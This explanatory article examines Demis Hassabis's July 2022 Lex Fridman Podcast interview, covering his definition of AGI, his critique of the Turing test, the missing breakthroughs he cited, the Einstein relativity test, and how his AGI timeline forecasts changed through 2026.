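# Demis Hassabis on the Lex Fridman Podcast, July 2022: his views on AGI before ChatGPT

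## The interview and what Hassabis meant by AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who was a chess prodigy and then a computer game designer before he founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010. He founded it with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google later bought it, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The company's larger purpose was always to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full breadth of a human mind. Lex Fridman, an American AI researcher who hosts a long-form interview podcast, published a conversation with Hassabis as episode 299 on 1 July 2022.

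Hassabis named no year, range of years or probability for AGI in the interview, which lasted two hours and ten minutes, and Fridman never asked him for one. Fridman came closest at 8:09, when he joked that the AI systems of the future would know which year they reached human-level intelligence, and then asked Hassabis when he first fell in love with programming. The "next 10 years" that Hassabis mentioned at 1:00:30 referred to his hope for a computer simulation of a living cell. Hassabis did explain fairly fully what he would count as AGI.

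Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive at the time of the interview. Google later merged DeepMind with another of its AI research teams to form Google DeepMind and put him in charge. On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) told staff that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and would continue to lead the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over running it. Hassabis explained that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the change to a restructuring after model delays and a series of prominent departures. *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported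 a 4 per cent fall in Alphabet's shares. Hassabis's explanation and Nolan's may both be true, but a memo about a reshuffle is a poor source for a careful forecast of AGI.

### The episode and its date

The chapter list on the episode's page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* (2022), runs from the Turing test through video games, protein folding, nuclear fusion and aliens to the meaning of life. The remarks on AGI are scattered among these topics, so timestamps help in finding them. Timestamps in the transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, are about six minutes earlier than those in the chapter list, probably because the podcast version opens with advertisements. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and it contains errors. At 22:38, for example, it has "God" where Fridman must have said "Gato", the name of a DeepMind system. The transcript also has no speaker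 labels, but the context nearly always makes clear who is talking.

The interview was recorded between 11 June and 1 July 2022, most likely in the second half of June. At 1:42:58 Fridman brings up the Google engineer who believed that LaMDA, one of Google's language models, was sentient. The *Washington Post* broke that story on 11 June. At 1:05:06 Hassabis says that *Science* put out a special issue "a couple of weeks ago" with the nuclear pore complex on its cover, a huge ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. That issue is dated 10 June.

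### AI in the summer of 2022

Most people at the time had never talked to a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. The best known was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and could write passable prose, but its users were mainly developers and researchers. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, about five months after the episode.

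In May 2022, weeks before the interview, DeepMind had presented Gato, its own attempt at a general system. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks. Gato played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The team converted every kind of data into the same kind of sequence. Text became word fragments, images became small square patches, button presses became whole numbers, and continuous readings such as the torque on a robot's joint went into 1,024 numbered bins. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learned to predict the next word or action in the sequence, so Gato played a game by predicting button presses.

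Gato learned by copying, and its game and simulation data came from specialist agents that had each mastered one task through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's performance, Gato passed 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the average human score or better in 23 Atari games, though the specialists it had copied still beat it. The network was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 because it had to run fast enough to control a robot in real time. At 5:55 Hassabis calls Gato "our most general agent" so far and says DeepMind was already scaling it up.

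### Why not the Turing test

Fridman began with the Turing test, which he still found compelling. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Hassabis called Turing one of his heroes but argued against using the test (2:17–3:20). He reads the 1950 paper as a thought experiment. Turing did not specify what the judge should know or how long the judge should have, and the result depends on both. Hassabis recalled someone claiming about a decade earlier that a very ordinary chatbot that pretended to be a child had passed. He was probably thinking of Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges at a London event in 2014. Hassabis said an AI expert who knew how the machine worked would be a very different judge.

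This is slightly unfair to Turing, who predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. But this was a forecast, and Turing never called it a pass mark, so Hassabis's complaint mostly stands.

Since then there has been a proper trial. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator typed to a human and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes and then had to pick the human. Over 1,023 games, this is how often the interrogators picked the machine:

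| System | With a persona prompt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA (a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s) | not tried | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tried | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored much higher in both groups of participants, so it passed the test as ordinarily understood.

The details mostly favour Hassabis, though. The persona prompt had the model play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, a milder version of the pretend child. It doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing the model. The result also depends on the threshold. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would still narrowly pass overall by Turing's own 70 per cent figure, but not by the 50 per cent standard. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did no better. Hassabis himself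 had cited ELIZA, at 1:45:00, as an example of how little it takes to fool some people.

The interrogators' methods help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who chose as human the witness that did not know something any AI should know. To pass, a model has to hide what it can do, which is odd for a test of intelligence.

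Hassabis put great weight on the judge's expertise, but Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people better at spotting the machine. However, the participants were students and online workers who reported their own level of knowledge, and none was the kind of expert interrogator Hassabis had in mind.

### Thousands of tasks, perhaps millions

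Hassabis proposed instead that researchers test a system on a wide range of tasks and see whether it reaches human level or better on "maybe thousands, perhaps even millions" of them, until the tasks cover the whole space of human thinking (3:20–3:41). Fridman objected that conversation might be enough, since a person can show almost any ability by talking about it. Hassabis agreed that language is our main tool for this but doubted that it is "the only modality that matters" (5:03). He came closest to a definition in the episode when he said that if a machine can "match or exceed human cognitive capabilities", in actions and creativity as well as in text, "then I think we have a true intelligence" (7:34–7:49).

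Hassabis does not use the word AGI in that sentence, but he uses it for the same goal throughout the rest of the conversation and offers no competing definition. It therefore seems fair to say that in 2022 he took AGI to mean a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across the whole range of tasks.

Hassabis has long emphasized range. He was a student in 1997 when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and he was more impressed by Kasparov (21:28–22:33). Kasparov could play chess at about the machine's level and also ride a bike, speak several languages and do politics, all with the same brain. Deep Blue's programmers had written grandmasters' knowledge into it by hand, and it could not even play tic-tac-toe. Hassabis concluded that it lacked generality and learning.

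DeepMind found learning easier to achieve than generality. AlphaGo learned, but it played only Go. Each of its successors needed less built-in knowledge (48:34–49:27): AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, AlphaZero dropped the features specific to Go and played other two-player games too, and MuZero did not need to be given the rules. These systems still worked in a narrow domain. Gato could do a far wider range of tasks but was mediocre at many of them. Hassabis expected such a trade-off, at least early on. He says at 1:39:33 that a general system starts out worse and less efficient than a specialised one, and compares this with the large, energy-hungry human brain, which evolution produced only once. In mid-2022, AGI in his sense would need to combine the strengths of DeepMind's superb narrow learners with those of Gato, a broad imitator.

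The proposal has two gaps as a practical test. The first is the choice of tasks. The team scored Gato on the same control tasks it had trained on, and a good result on those is weak evidence of how a system would perform on an unfamiliar task. A longer list of tasks doesn't solve this if developers can train on them. Hassabis was at least broadly aware of the problem, since he said that the thing to test was "generalizability" (3:57).

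The other gap is the phrase "human level", which doesn't specify which humans. Kasparov and a beginner, for example, play chess at very different levels. *Levels of AGI*, a November 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers, partly closed this gap. It graded breadth and performance separately and measured performance against skilled adults, so that a "competent" system reaches the median and an "expert" one the 90th percentile. It gave that year's chatbots the lowest AGI grade, "emerging".

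### The definition since 2022

Hassabis held to the same idea when he returned to the show in 2025. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he said that a "true AGI system" would need a model of how the physical world works (18:06), which fits his earlier insistence that language is not everything. His view of how a machine might acquire such a model had changed, however. He used to think it would probably have to act in the world, with a robot body or at least a simulated one, but Google's video generator Veo 3 had surprised him by apparently learning a good deal of everyday physics from videos.

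In October 2026, Hassabis still defined AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, rather than strong scores on narrow tests, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of the same *Wall Street Journal* profile, reports that he required original thought above all. It also says he dismissed results on GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench, popular benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, as optimisation for narrow tasks. That account is second-hand and jokey, so its wording may not be exact. The emphasis on originality sounds stronger than in 2022, when creativity was one item in a list, although he set a high bar for it elsewhere in that conversation.

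The definition of AGI now affects whether people say it has arrived. 程 also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had arrived when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Seven weeks later, Hassabis was still speaking of AGI as something in the future.

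## The breakthroughs he thought AGI still needed

At 51:35 Fridman asked Hassabis whether people looking back in 200 years would say that intelligence was solved through ideas or engineering. Hassabis said it was a combination whose proportions had shifted over time, with ideas mattering most in DeepMind's early days. He counted "three or four" huge leaps since 2010, mentioning deep reinforcement learning, the scaling up of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), transformers and AlphaGo, and added that "maybe there's a few more still needed" (54:34–55:21). He expected engineering and data to matter more as AGI got closer. He said GPT-3 and other large models, including DeepMind's own, had shown that scale was "clearly gonna be a necessary, but perhaps not sufficient part" of the solution.

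By saying "maybe" and "perhaps", Hassabis left open the possibility that scale alone would be enough. He also counted scaling up deep learning as one of the leaps, so he did not distinguish very sharply between new ideas and more scale.

At least one senior colleague thought AGI needed no more breakthroughs. In May 2022, just after the release of Gato, Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind research director and the last-named author of the Gato paper, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that it was "all about scale now". He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, and to give them more kinds of data and "smarter memory". Hassabis has since said that memory, among other things, may need a breakthrough. The two men probably agreed on much of the remaining work and differed over whether it required new ideas.

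Hassabis's view of scale has hardly changed since. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that large general-purpose models would certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the only debate was whether they would be the only component. If pushed, he would guess that AGI also needed "one or two" big innovations. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, he called whether scale is enough "an open empirical question". By April 2026 he thought scaling still brought gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The drop from "a few" missing leaps to "one or two" may mean nothing, since he was speaking loosely both times, though it would make sense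 if researchers had made one or two in between.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and invention

Hassabis did not say in this passage what the missing leaps were, but half an hour earlier he had described something that AI could not yet do. Fridman had asked whether an AI could design games that people would find as compelling as possible. Hassabis answered by describing three levels of creativity, which he defined as coming up with something original that is useful for a purpose (24:41–27:13).

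The lowest level is interpolation, a kind of averaging. A system that has seen millions of pictures of cats can produce an average-looking cat. The middle level is extrapolation. His example was AlphaGo, which played millions of games against itself and found strategies that no human had thought of in thousands of years. He singled out move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. The highest level is invention. An AI would reach it by inventing Go, or a game as good as Go, not just by finding a brilliant new move. Hassabis thought an AI might do this one day, but in 2022 he thought AI had reached only the first two levels, "not true invention".

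He explained that nobody knew how to give a program the task. He would ask a human designer for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn, many lifetimes to master, and three or four hours to finish. Go fits that description, but he said researchers could not yet specify such abstract notions to an AI system. He also thought the systems lacked high-level concepts "that they truly understand" and can combine.

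The task is no longer very hard to specify, since anyone can type that brief into a chatbot and get a set of rules back in seconds. It is still hard to tell whether the game is any good. AlphaGo could learn from its own games because each one ended in a win or a loss, but there is no such signal for beauty or for depth that outlasts a lifetime. Inventing Go therefore lacks a clear objective to maximise, which Hassabis listed in his conversation with Manyika as one of three things that make a problem suitable for current AI. The other two are a huge space of possible solutions and enough data or a simulator to learn from.

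His point about concepts has better evidence. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues. They gave an orbital mechanics model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. It produced a different wrong law for each system. A student who had grasped the concept of gravity would have used one law everywhere. The model was specialised, so the result may not apply to the largest general ones.

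Hassabis may also have set a higher standard for invention than people have ever met. Just before he laid out his levels, he admired how chess makes the bishop and the knight so different yet equal in value, and he credited that balance to humanity's work "over hundreds of years" (24:09). Players changed the rules many times, and the modern moves of the queen and bishop date only from the late fifteenth century. Nobody knows who invented Go, or whether any one person did. At 28:00, Hassabis describes a system he would have loved to have as a designer, which would play a game tens of millions of times overnight and adjust the rules until they balanced. He presents it as an aid to designers, but it sounds like a faster version of how chess developed.

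### The Einstein test

Hassabis returned to invention when Fridman asked whether an AI would ever undeniably earn a Nobel Prize (1:07:35). He said that depended on who sets the goals, comes up with the hypotheses and decides which problems to tackle. To deserve the credit, an AI would have to produce a new conjecture "out of the blue", without human scientists specifying it (1:08:41–1:09:23). He gave general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as an example and compared it to inventing Go.

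In the discussion of games, an AI would count as an inventor if it met a brief written by a person, but for the Nobel Prize it would also have to find the problem. Many human laureates would fail that requirement. Hassabis, for example, shared his own prize for work on protein structure prediction, which had been a famous open problem for fifty years.

He later turned the relativity example into a test. In a January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He gave Manyika a more exact version, which was to train a model only on knowledge from before a 1910 cutoff and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he said. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he moved the cutoff to 1911, the year Kanchwala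 also gives in an account of his October profile.

The test is appealing because everybody already accepts the value of the discovery. If an AI proposed a new theory of gravity today, physicists might need decades to find out whether it was right.

The choice of year matters because Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the starting idea of general relativity, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read both, so it would not need his first insight, but it would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the equations, which took Einstein years. A stricter version would use a cutoff of about 1901 and require the model to come up with special relativity, since Einstein had published nothing on the subject by then.

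This matters for the argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper by the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy. He separates three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws consequences from premises, induction finds general rules in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and nobody can deduce premises. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly do the deduction, but argues that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions. If he is right, a 1911 cutoff gives the model part of the answer.

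Several people have tried a version of the test. 张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it phenomena that later led to quantum theory and relativity. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without following the reasoning.

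Hla's result is weak evidence about the best systems because his model was only about a fiftieth the size of GPT-3. It had 3.3 billion parameters and learned from roughly 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. A much larger model would need much more text, and the supply of writing from before 1911 is limited.

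The opposite danger is that text from later years leaks into the training data. 张 reports that a model Nick Levine and his colleagues built, which was meant to contain nothing from after 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Archives misdate documents, and digitisation adds errors. Hassabis touched on this difficulty in 2022, when he said it is "very hard to know" exactly what was known in the time of the greatest scientists (1:11:42). A small model trained on clean data may therefore be too weak to pass the test, while a large one may pass because its data included a misdated textbook.

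### His later lists of missing abilities

Since 2025 Hassabis has also given more practical lists of what AI lacks. The table combines his January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, two conversations from early 2026, one with Kantrowitz and one with Manyika, and his April 2026 podcast remarks as The Decoder reported them.

| Missing ability | January 2025 | Early 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
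| Long-term planning | yes | yes | yes |
| Better memory | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency | yes | yes | yes |
| Reasoning | yes | yes | – |
| Inventing hypotheses | yes | yes | – |
| Continual learning | – | yes | yes |
| More efficient use of context | – | yes | – |

Hassabis names planning, memory and consistency every time. He uses "consistency" to mean that a system that answers one question brilliantly should not fail badly on a slight variation of it. Google's Deep Think model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, yet he told Manyika that such systems could still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone changed the wording. In April he called them "jagged intelligences".

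Continual learning is the new item. A language model can look something up and use it within a conversation, but its parameters normally stop changing when training ends. Hassabis wants models that keep learning while in use and retain only what matters, as he thinks the brain does. He pointed out that AlphaZero and its relatives had learned continually in games, but said that researchers had not yet solved the problem for large general models. Relatedly, he wants more efficient context, because a model can take into account only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window.

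Reasoning is the item most likely to have dropped off Hassabis's list. He named it without qualification in January 2025. A year later he told Kantrowitz that AGI needed better "long-term" reasoning, though he still mentioned problems with reasoning to Manyika. The Decoder's April list omitted reasoning, but its account is only a few sentences long, so the omission proves little. Invention is missing from it too, yet Hassabis was talking about the Einstein test again in October. That same month, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome.

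None of these lists includes, by name, the abstract concepts that he complained in 2022 AI systems could not yet form and combine. That idea may partly remain in his view that AGI needs a model of the physical world. He told Kantrowitz in 2026 that such a model would let systems plan over long periods.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic writing under *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* complained that Hassabis did not seem sure he knew the full list. He added continual learning only later, which gives the complaint some support. Still, three items have stayed on the list through more than a year of rapid progress, which suggests that he has a fairly settled view of at least part of the problem.

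### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best available check on his claim that AI is capable of extrapolation "but not true invention". In January 2026, Hassabis was unimpressed by AI solutions to problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He told Kantrowitz that solving them, no matter how many, was "far, far from" true invention or from what someone like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the great self-taught Indian mathematician, could do.

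One result from later in the year is harder to dismiss. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's. According to 张, Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI did not use brute force and introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan added that it had combined ideas already in the literature, and he did not think it was a leap like Einstein's.

Mathematics suits AI by Hassabis's criteria. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system has a clear objective, which it lacks when designing a beautiful game. Zahavy also expects AI to do well at deduction from established premises. Success in mathematics may therefore be weak evidence that AI could invent a theory of physics.

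The May result could mean that AI has begun to invent. Mullainathan saw small new abstractions in the solution, and it is hard to see how an AI could get them by averaging known proofs. It may be fairest to compare the AI to Hassabis's games designer, who also works to someone else's brief.

The other reading is that a person still chose the problem, since the question the AI settled in May was one Erdős had asked. Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that true creativity would mean coming up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The AI's result falls short of the standard Hassabis set for a Nobel Prize in 2022, however new the method was.

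Both readings of "not true invention" are partly right, because Hassabis used "invention" for two abilities. The claim that AI cannot create new abstract ideas was reasonable in 2022 but now looks too strong, at least in mathematics. The claim that AI does not find its own important problems may still be true.

Hassabis asks for conjectures that are beautiful or meaningful, so a machine that merely produces conjectures would not be enough. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti was already doing that in the 1980s, and the mathematician Fan Chung proved one of its conjectures in 1988. Judging whether a conjecture is beautiful or meaningful takes time. Much of the Riemann hypothesis's importance comes from the many results that later mathematicians derived from it. If an AI posed an equally good conjecture in 2026, mathematicians might need years to recognize its value.

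## When he expected AGI

Hassabis did not say in 2022 how long the missing breakthroughs would take. He mentioned several stretches of time, one or two of which a listener could easily mistake for an AGI forecast. The longest, "many decades from now" (1:23:19), came after Fridman asked whether AI might lead to major discoveries in physics. Hassabis imagined scientists using AI to build new instruments and then testing very deep ideas, such as how much information the smallest unit of space and time can hold. He also mentioned "the decades to come" (1:25:05) when he was talking about AI reaching its full potential to speed up science.

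The other time spans in the transcript also concern science. Hassabis expected many of the big breakthroughs of "the next few decades" to come from new links between separate fields (1:10:13), and he hoped for a virtual cell within about ten years. When Fridman asked about an AI earning a Nobel Prize in the 21st century (1:07:45), the only timing Hassabis gave was "one day".

The "many decades" remark may hint at what Hassabis expected of AGI, but it is too weak to support a conclusion. He had just said that physics should be one of AGI's first uses (1:21:00), so the new instruments would probably come after AGI. By 2026 he was predicting that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Someone who believed that, and expected AGI around 2030, would be unlikely to think a better instrument would take many decades. So in 2022 he may have expected AGI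 to arrive later or to change things more slowly. But he was speaking off the cuff, and big physics experiments take a long time. The Large Hadron Collider took about 25 years from the first discussions to the first collisions.

### A date from the rate of leaps

The interview has enough information to calculate a rough date, though Hassabis never did so himself. He counted three or four huge leaps in the twelve years since 2010, or one every three to four years. If his "few more" meant two or three, they would take six to twelve years at the same rate, which would put AGI between 2028 and 2034.

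There is good reason to distrust the rate, because the leaps he listed were not evenly spaced. DeepMind's Atari-playing system dates from 2013, AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol from 2016 and the transformer from 2017. Apart from the continued scaling up of deep learning, his list has nothing from the five years before the interview. This could mean that the leaps had stopped. But AI also had more money and people by 2022, which could speed up progress, since a bigger field can work on several problems at once. Hassabis recalled that in 2010 it was "difficult to get two cents together" for AI, whereas by 2022 raising funds was easy (52:43).

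The calculation also assumes that AGI arrives as soon as the last leap is made, but engineers need time to make use of a new idea. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. The answer depends heavily on what "a few" means. Four more leaps could take until 2038, and none would be needed if scale turned out to be enough. At most, the interview is consistent with a date of around 2030.

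### Before ChatGPT

According to The Decoder, Hassabis told the 20VC podcast in April 2026 that he still expected AGI in 2030, and that his assessment had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted it would take 20 years. If so, he expected AGI in about eight years when he spoke to Fridman in 2022 but didn't say so.

Legg's half of this story is well documented. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his estimate for human-level AI had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. There is less evidence that Hassabis consistently shared the forecast. In February 2015, when reporters asked about Elon Musk's warnings, he said that AI worth worrying about was still decades away. Two decades from then would be 2035. He had a motive to calm people down, and AI can be dangerous without being AGI, but the remark doesn't fit well with a private forecast of fifteen years.

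He also recalled having doubts early on. In a 2026 talk at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), he said that DeepMind's first Atari system went months without winning a point at Pong. The company was running out of money, and he wondered whether it was ten or even twenty years too early. The twenty-year plan seems to have been real, but "hasn't changed" probably overstates how steady his view was at the time.

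TIME interviewed him in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, and its profile has no date for AGI either. He warned that AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and asked competitors to be more careful. When he spoke about sharing the wealth from AGI, he added "if it gets realized", an ordinary caution that is consistent with almost any timeline.

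A forecast of 2030 would have been much earlier than most of his field expected. In the summer of 2022, for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey drew 738 responses, and the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2059. This is a harder target than Hassabis's definition of AGI because it includes physical work, but that difference is unlikely to account for three decades. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, recalled that even acknowledging the possibility of AGI had seemed fringe in 2022.

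### His forecasts from 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT, Hassabis often put numbers on when he expected AGI, and most of them are recorded in his own words. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, quoted him from a conference that May. Perrigo published an edited interview with him, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript of his Davos panel in January 2026. The two sources for May 2026 are Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, which mostly paraphrases his forecast, and a transcript of his Stanford talk. The transcription software wrote the year as "20, 30", but he had just said that AGI was only a few years away, so he must have meant 2030.

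The October 2026 figure comes from two second-hand accounts of the *Wall Street Journal* profile, one by Kanchwala and the other 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Both report that he now expected AGI in two to three years. The Chinese article isn't fully reliable, though, since it gives his Stanford forecast as three to five years with an error of at most one year.

The implied date in this table is the date of each statement plus the number of years he gave.

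| When | What he said | Kind of claim | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | possibility | by 2033 | Bove |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | best guess | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| April 2025 | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | loose guess | 2030–2035 | Perrigo |
| July 2025 | "50% chance" in the next five years, "so by 2030" | median | 2030 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
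| January 2026 | "still on the same kind of timeline", when asked about 50% by the end of the decade | median | about 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| April 2026 | "very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" | likely | by 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 (paraphrase) | best guess | 2029–2030 | Axios |
| May 2026 | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | best guess | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
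| October 2026 | two to three years (second-hand) | best guess | 2028–2029 | Kanchwala |

These are different kinds of statement, so they don't form a single series. Only the forecasts of July 2025 and January 2026 are medians, meaning that he thought AGI was as likely to come after the date as before it. Fridman missed this distinction in 2025 when he said Hassabis had "estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030", and Hassabis corrected this to a 50 per cent chance (52:07–52:33).

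The May 2023 remark is a much weaker claim than a median forecast. Someone who thought AGI would most likely arrive in 2040 could honestly say that it "could" be a few years away. The headline on Bove's article included "just a few years" but left out "maybe within a decade". The April 2026 remark is probably a slightly stronger claim than a median forecast, since "very good chance" suggests better than even odds, though it also allows a few more months than the Davos forecast.

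The Stanford forecast is the most surprising if he meant it literally. In January he had given AGI about a 50% chance of arriving after the end of the decade. Four months later he gave the same central date, but "plus or minus a year" left almost no chance of AGI arriving after 2031, which made the forecast much more aggressive. He introduced the figure with "maybe like", so he was probably being casual.

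In January 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, in April he said five to ten, and in July he gave even odds of AGI within five years. Nothing obvious happened in AI that spring to explain why his estimate lengthened and then shortened. He told Perrigo that it was "like a probability distribution" and that a shorter wait wouldn't surprise him. Most likely, he had one broad distribution in mind and described different parts of it on different days. If so, a shift of a year or two between interviews may mean very little.

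### How far the date moved

Hassabis's estimate of the time left until AGI fell from "maybe within a decade" in May 2023 to two or three years in October 2026. Much of that drop is because nearly three and a half years had passed. This is clearest between July 2025 and May 2026, when his central date stayed at 2030 and the wait shrank from five years to about four.

In October 2026 Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He now expected AGI in two to three years, whereas a forecast of 2030 would have meant three to four. According to Kanchwala, the profile put his forecast from earlier in the year at three to five years. Counting from April, the middle of that range is April 2030, while the middle of the October range is April 2029. On these figures the expected wait fell by a year and a half, but six months of that had already passed, so his expected date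 moved one year earlier. Kanchwala adds that other outlets had reported longer ranges from Davos and from the February summit in New Delhi, which would make the change larger.

In January 2025 Hassabis had also said AGI was three to five years away, a range centered on January 2029. In October 2026 he forecast a date three months later than that. His expected date seems to have moved out to about 2030 and then back.

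He seems to have become more confident in 2026. He told Axios that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he said at Stanford that several things had arrived sooner than he expected, particularly useful AI agents. 澎湃新闻 also attributes the October change to progress at his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, but doesn't quote him saying so. A real change of about a year is plausible, but his remarks usually vary by about that much.

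If Hassabis had expected AGI in 2030 from the start, his forecast changed much less than the wider field's. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023, the year by which respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI had moved from 2059 to 2047.

### The missing abilities and the short forecasts

His forecasts are hard to reconcile with his list of what AI still lacked. In January 2025 he gave Kantrowitz that list and, moments later, said that AGI was probably three to five years off. In January 2026 he still thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients". At the old rate of one leap every three to four years, finding them would take three to eight years, so they would arrive between 2029 and 2034. That October he forecast AGI in two to three years, which is barely enough time to find one.

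At least in 2025, Hassabis could consistently believe that major pieces might be missing and still give even odds of AGI by 2030. He told Fridman that July that it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or whether scaling existing methods would be enough (1:04:17). As a hypothetical example, if he gave AGI an 80 per cent chance by 2030 with scaling alone and a 20 per cent chance if new ideas were needed, the average would be 50 per cent, which matches his forecast.

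This is harder to do for 2026, because he leaned towards thinking one or two new ideas were needed while his date for AGI came closer. He must have expected those ideas soon, perhaps with help from AI. He told Axios that coding agents were producing a "soft self-improvement" by making engineers much more productive. At Davos he said that a loop in which AI improves itself could speed things up, but that nobody yet knew whether it would work without a human involved. If AI shortens the time between leaps, the old rate is too low an estimate. However, in 2025 he had doubted that existing systems could have come up with something as big as the transformer (1:02:03), and the missing ideas may be that big.

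Hassabis said on the 20VC podcast that the field was "pretty much on track" with Legg's twenty-year timeline. He also listed AI's missing abilities in that April interview, so he clearly saw no contradiction between the two. His career gives him some grounds for optimism, because he has repeatedly seen missing abilities arrive early. He recalled in 2022 that everyone had thought a program like AlphaGo was impossible or at least a decade away (50:08). He said at Stanford that most people had expected protein structure prediction to take another ten or twenty years because data and suitable methods were lacking. Even the Pong player, hopeless at first, began to win soon after its first point.

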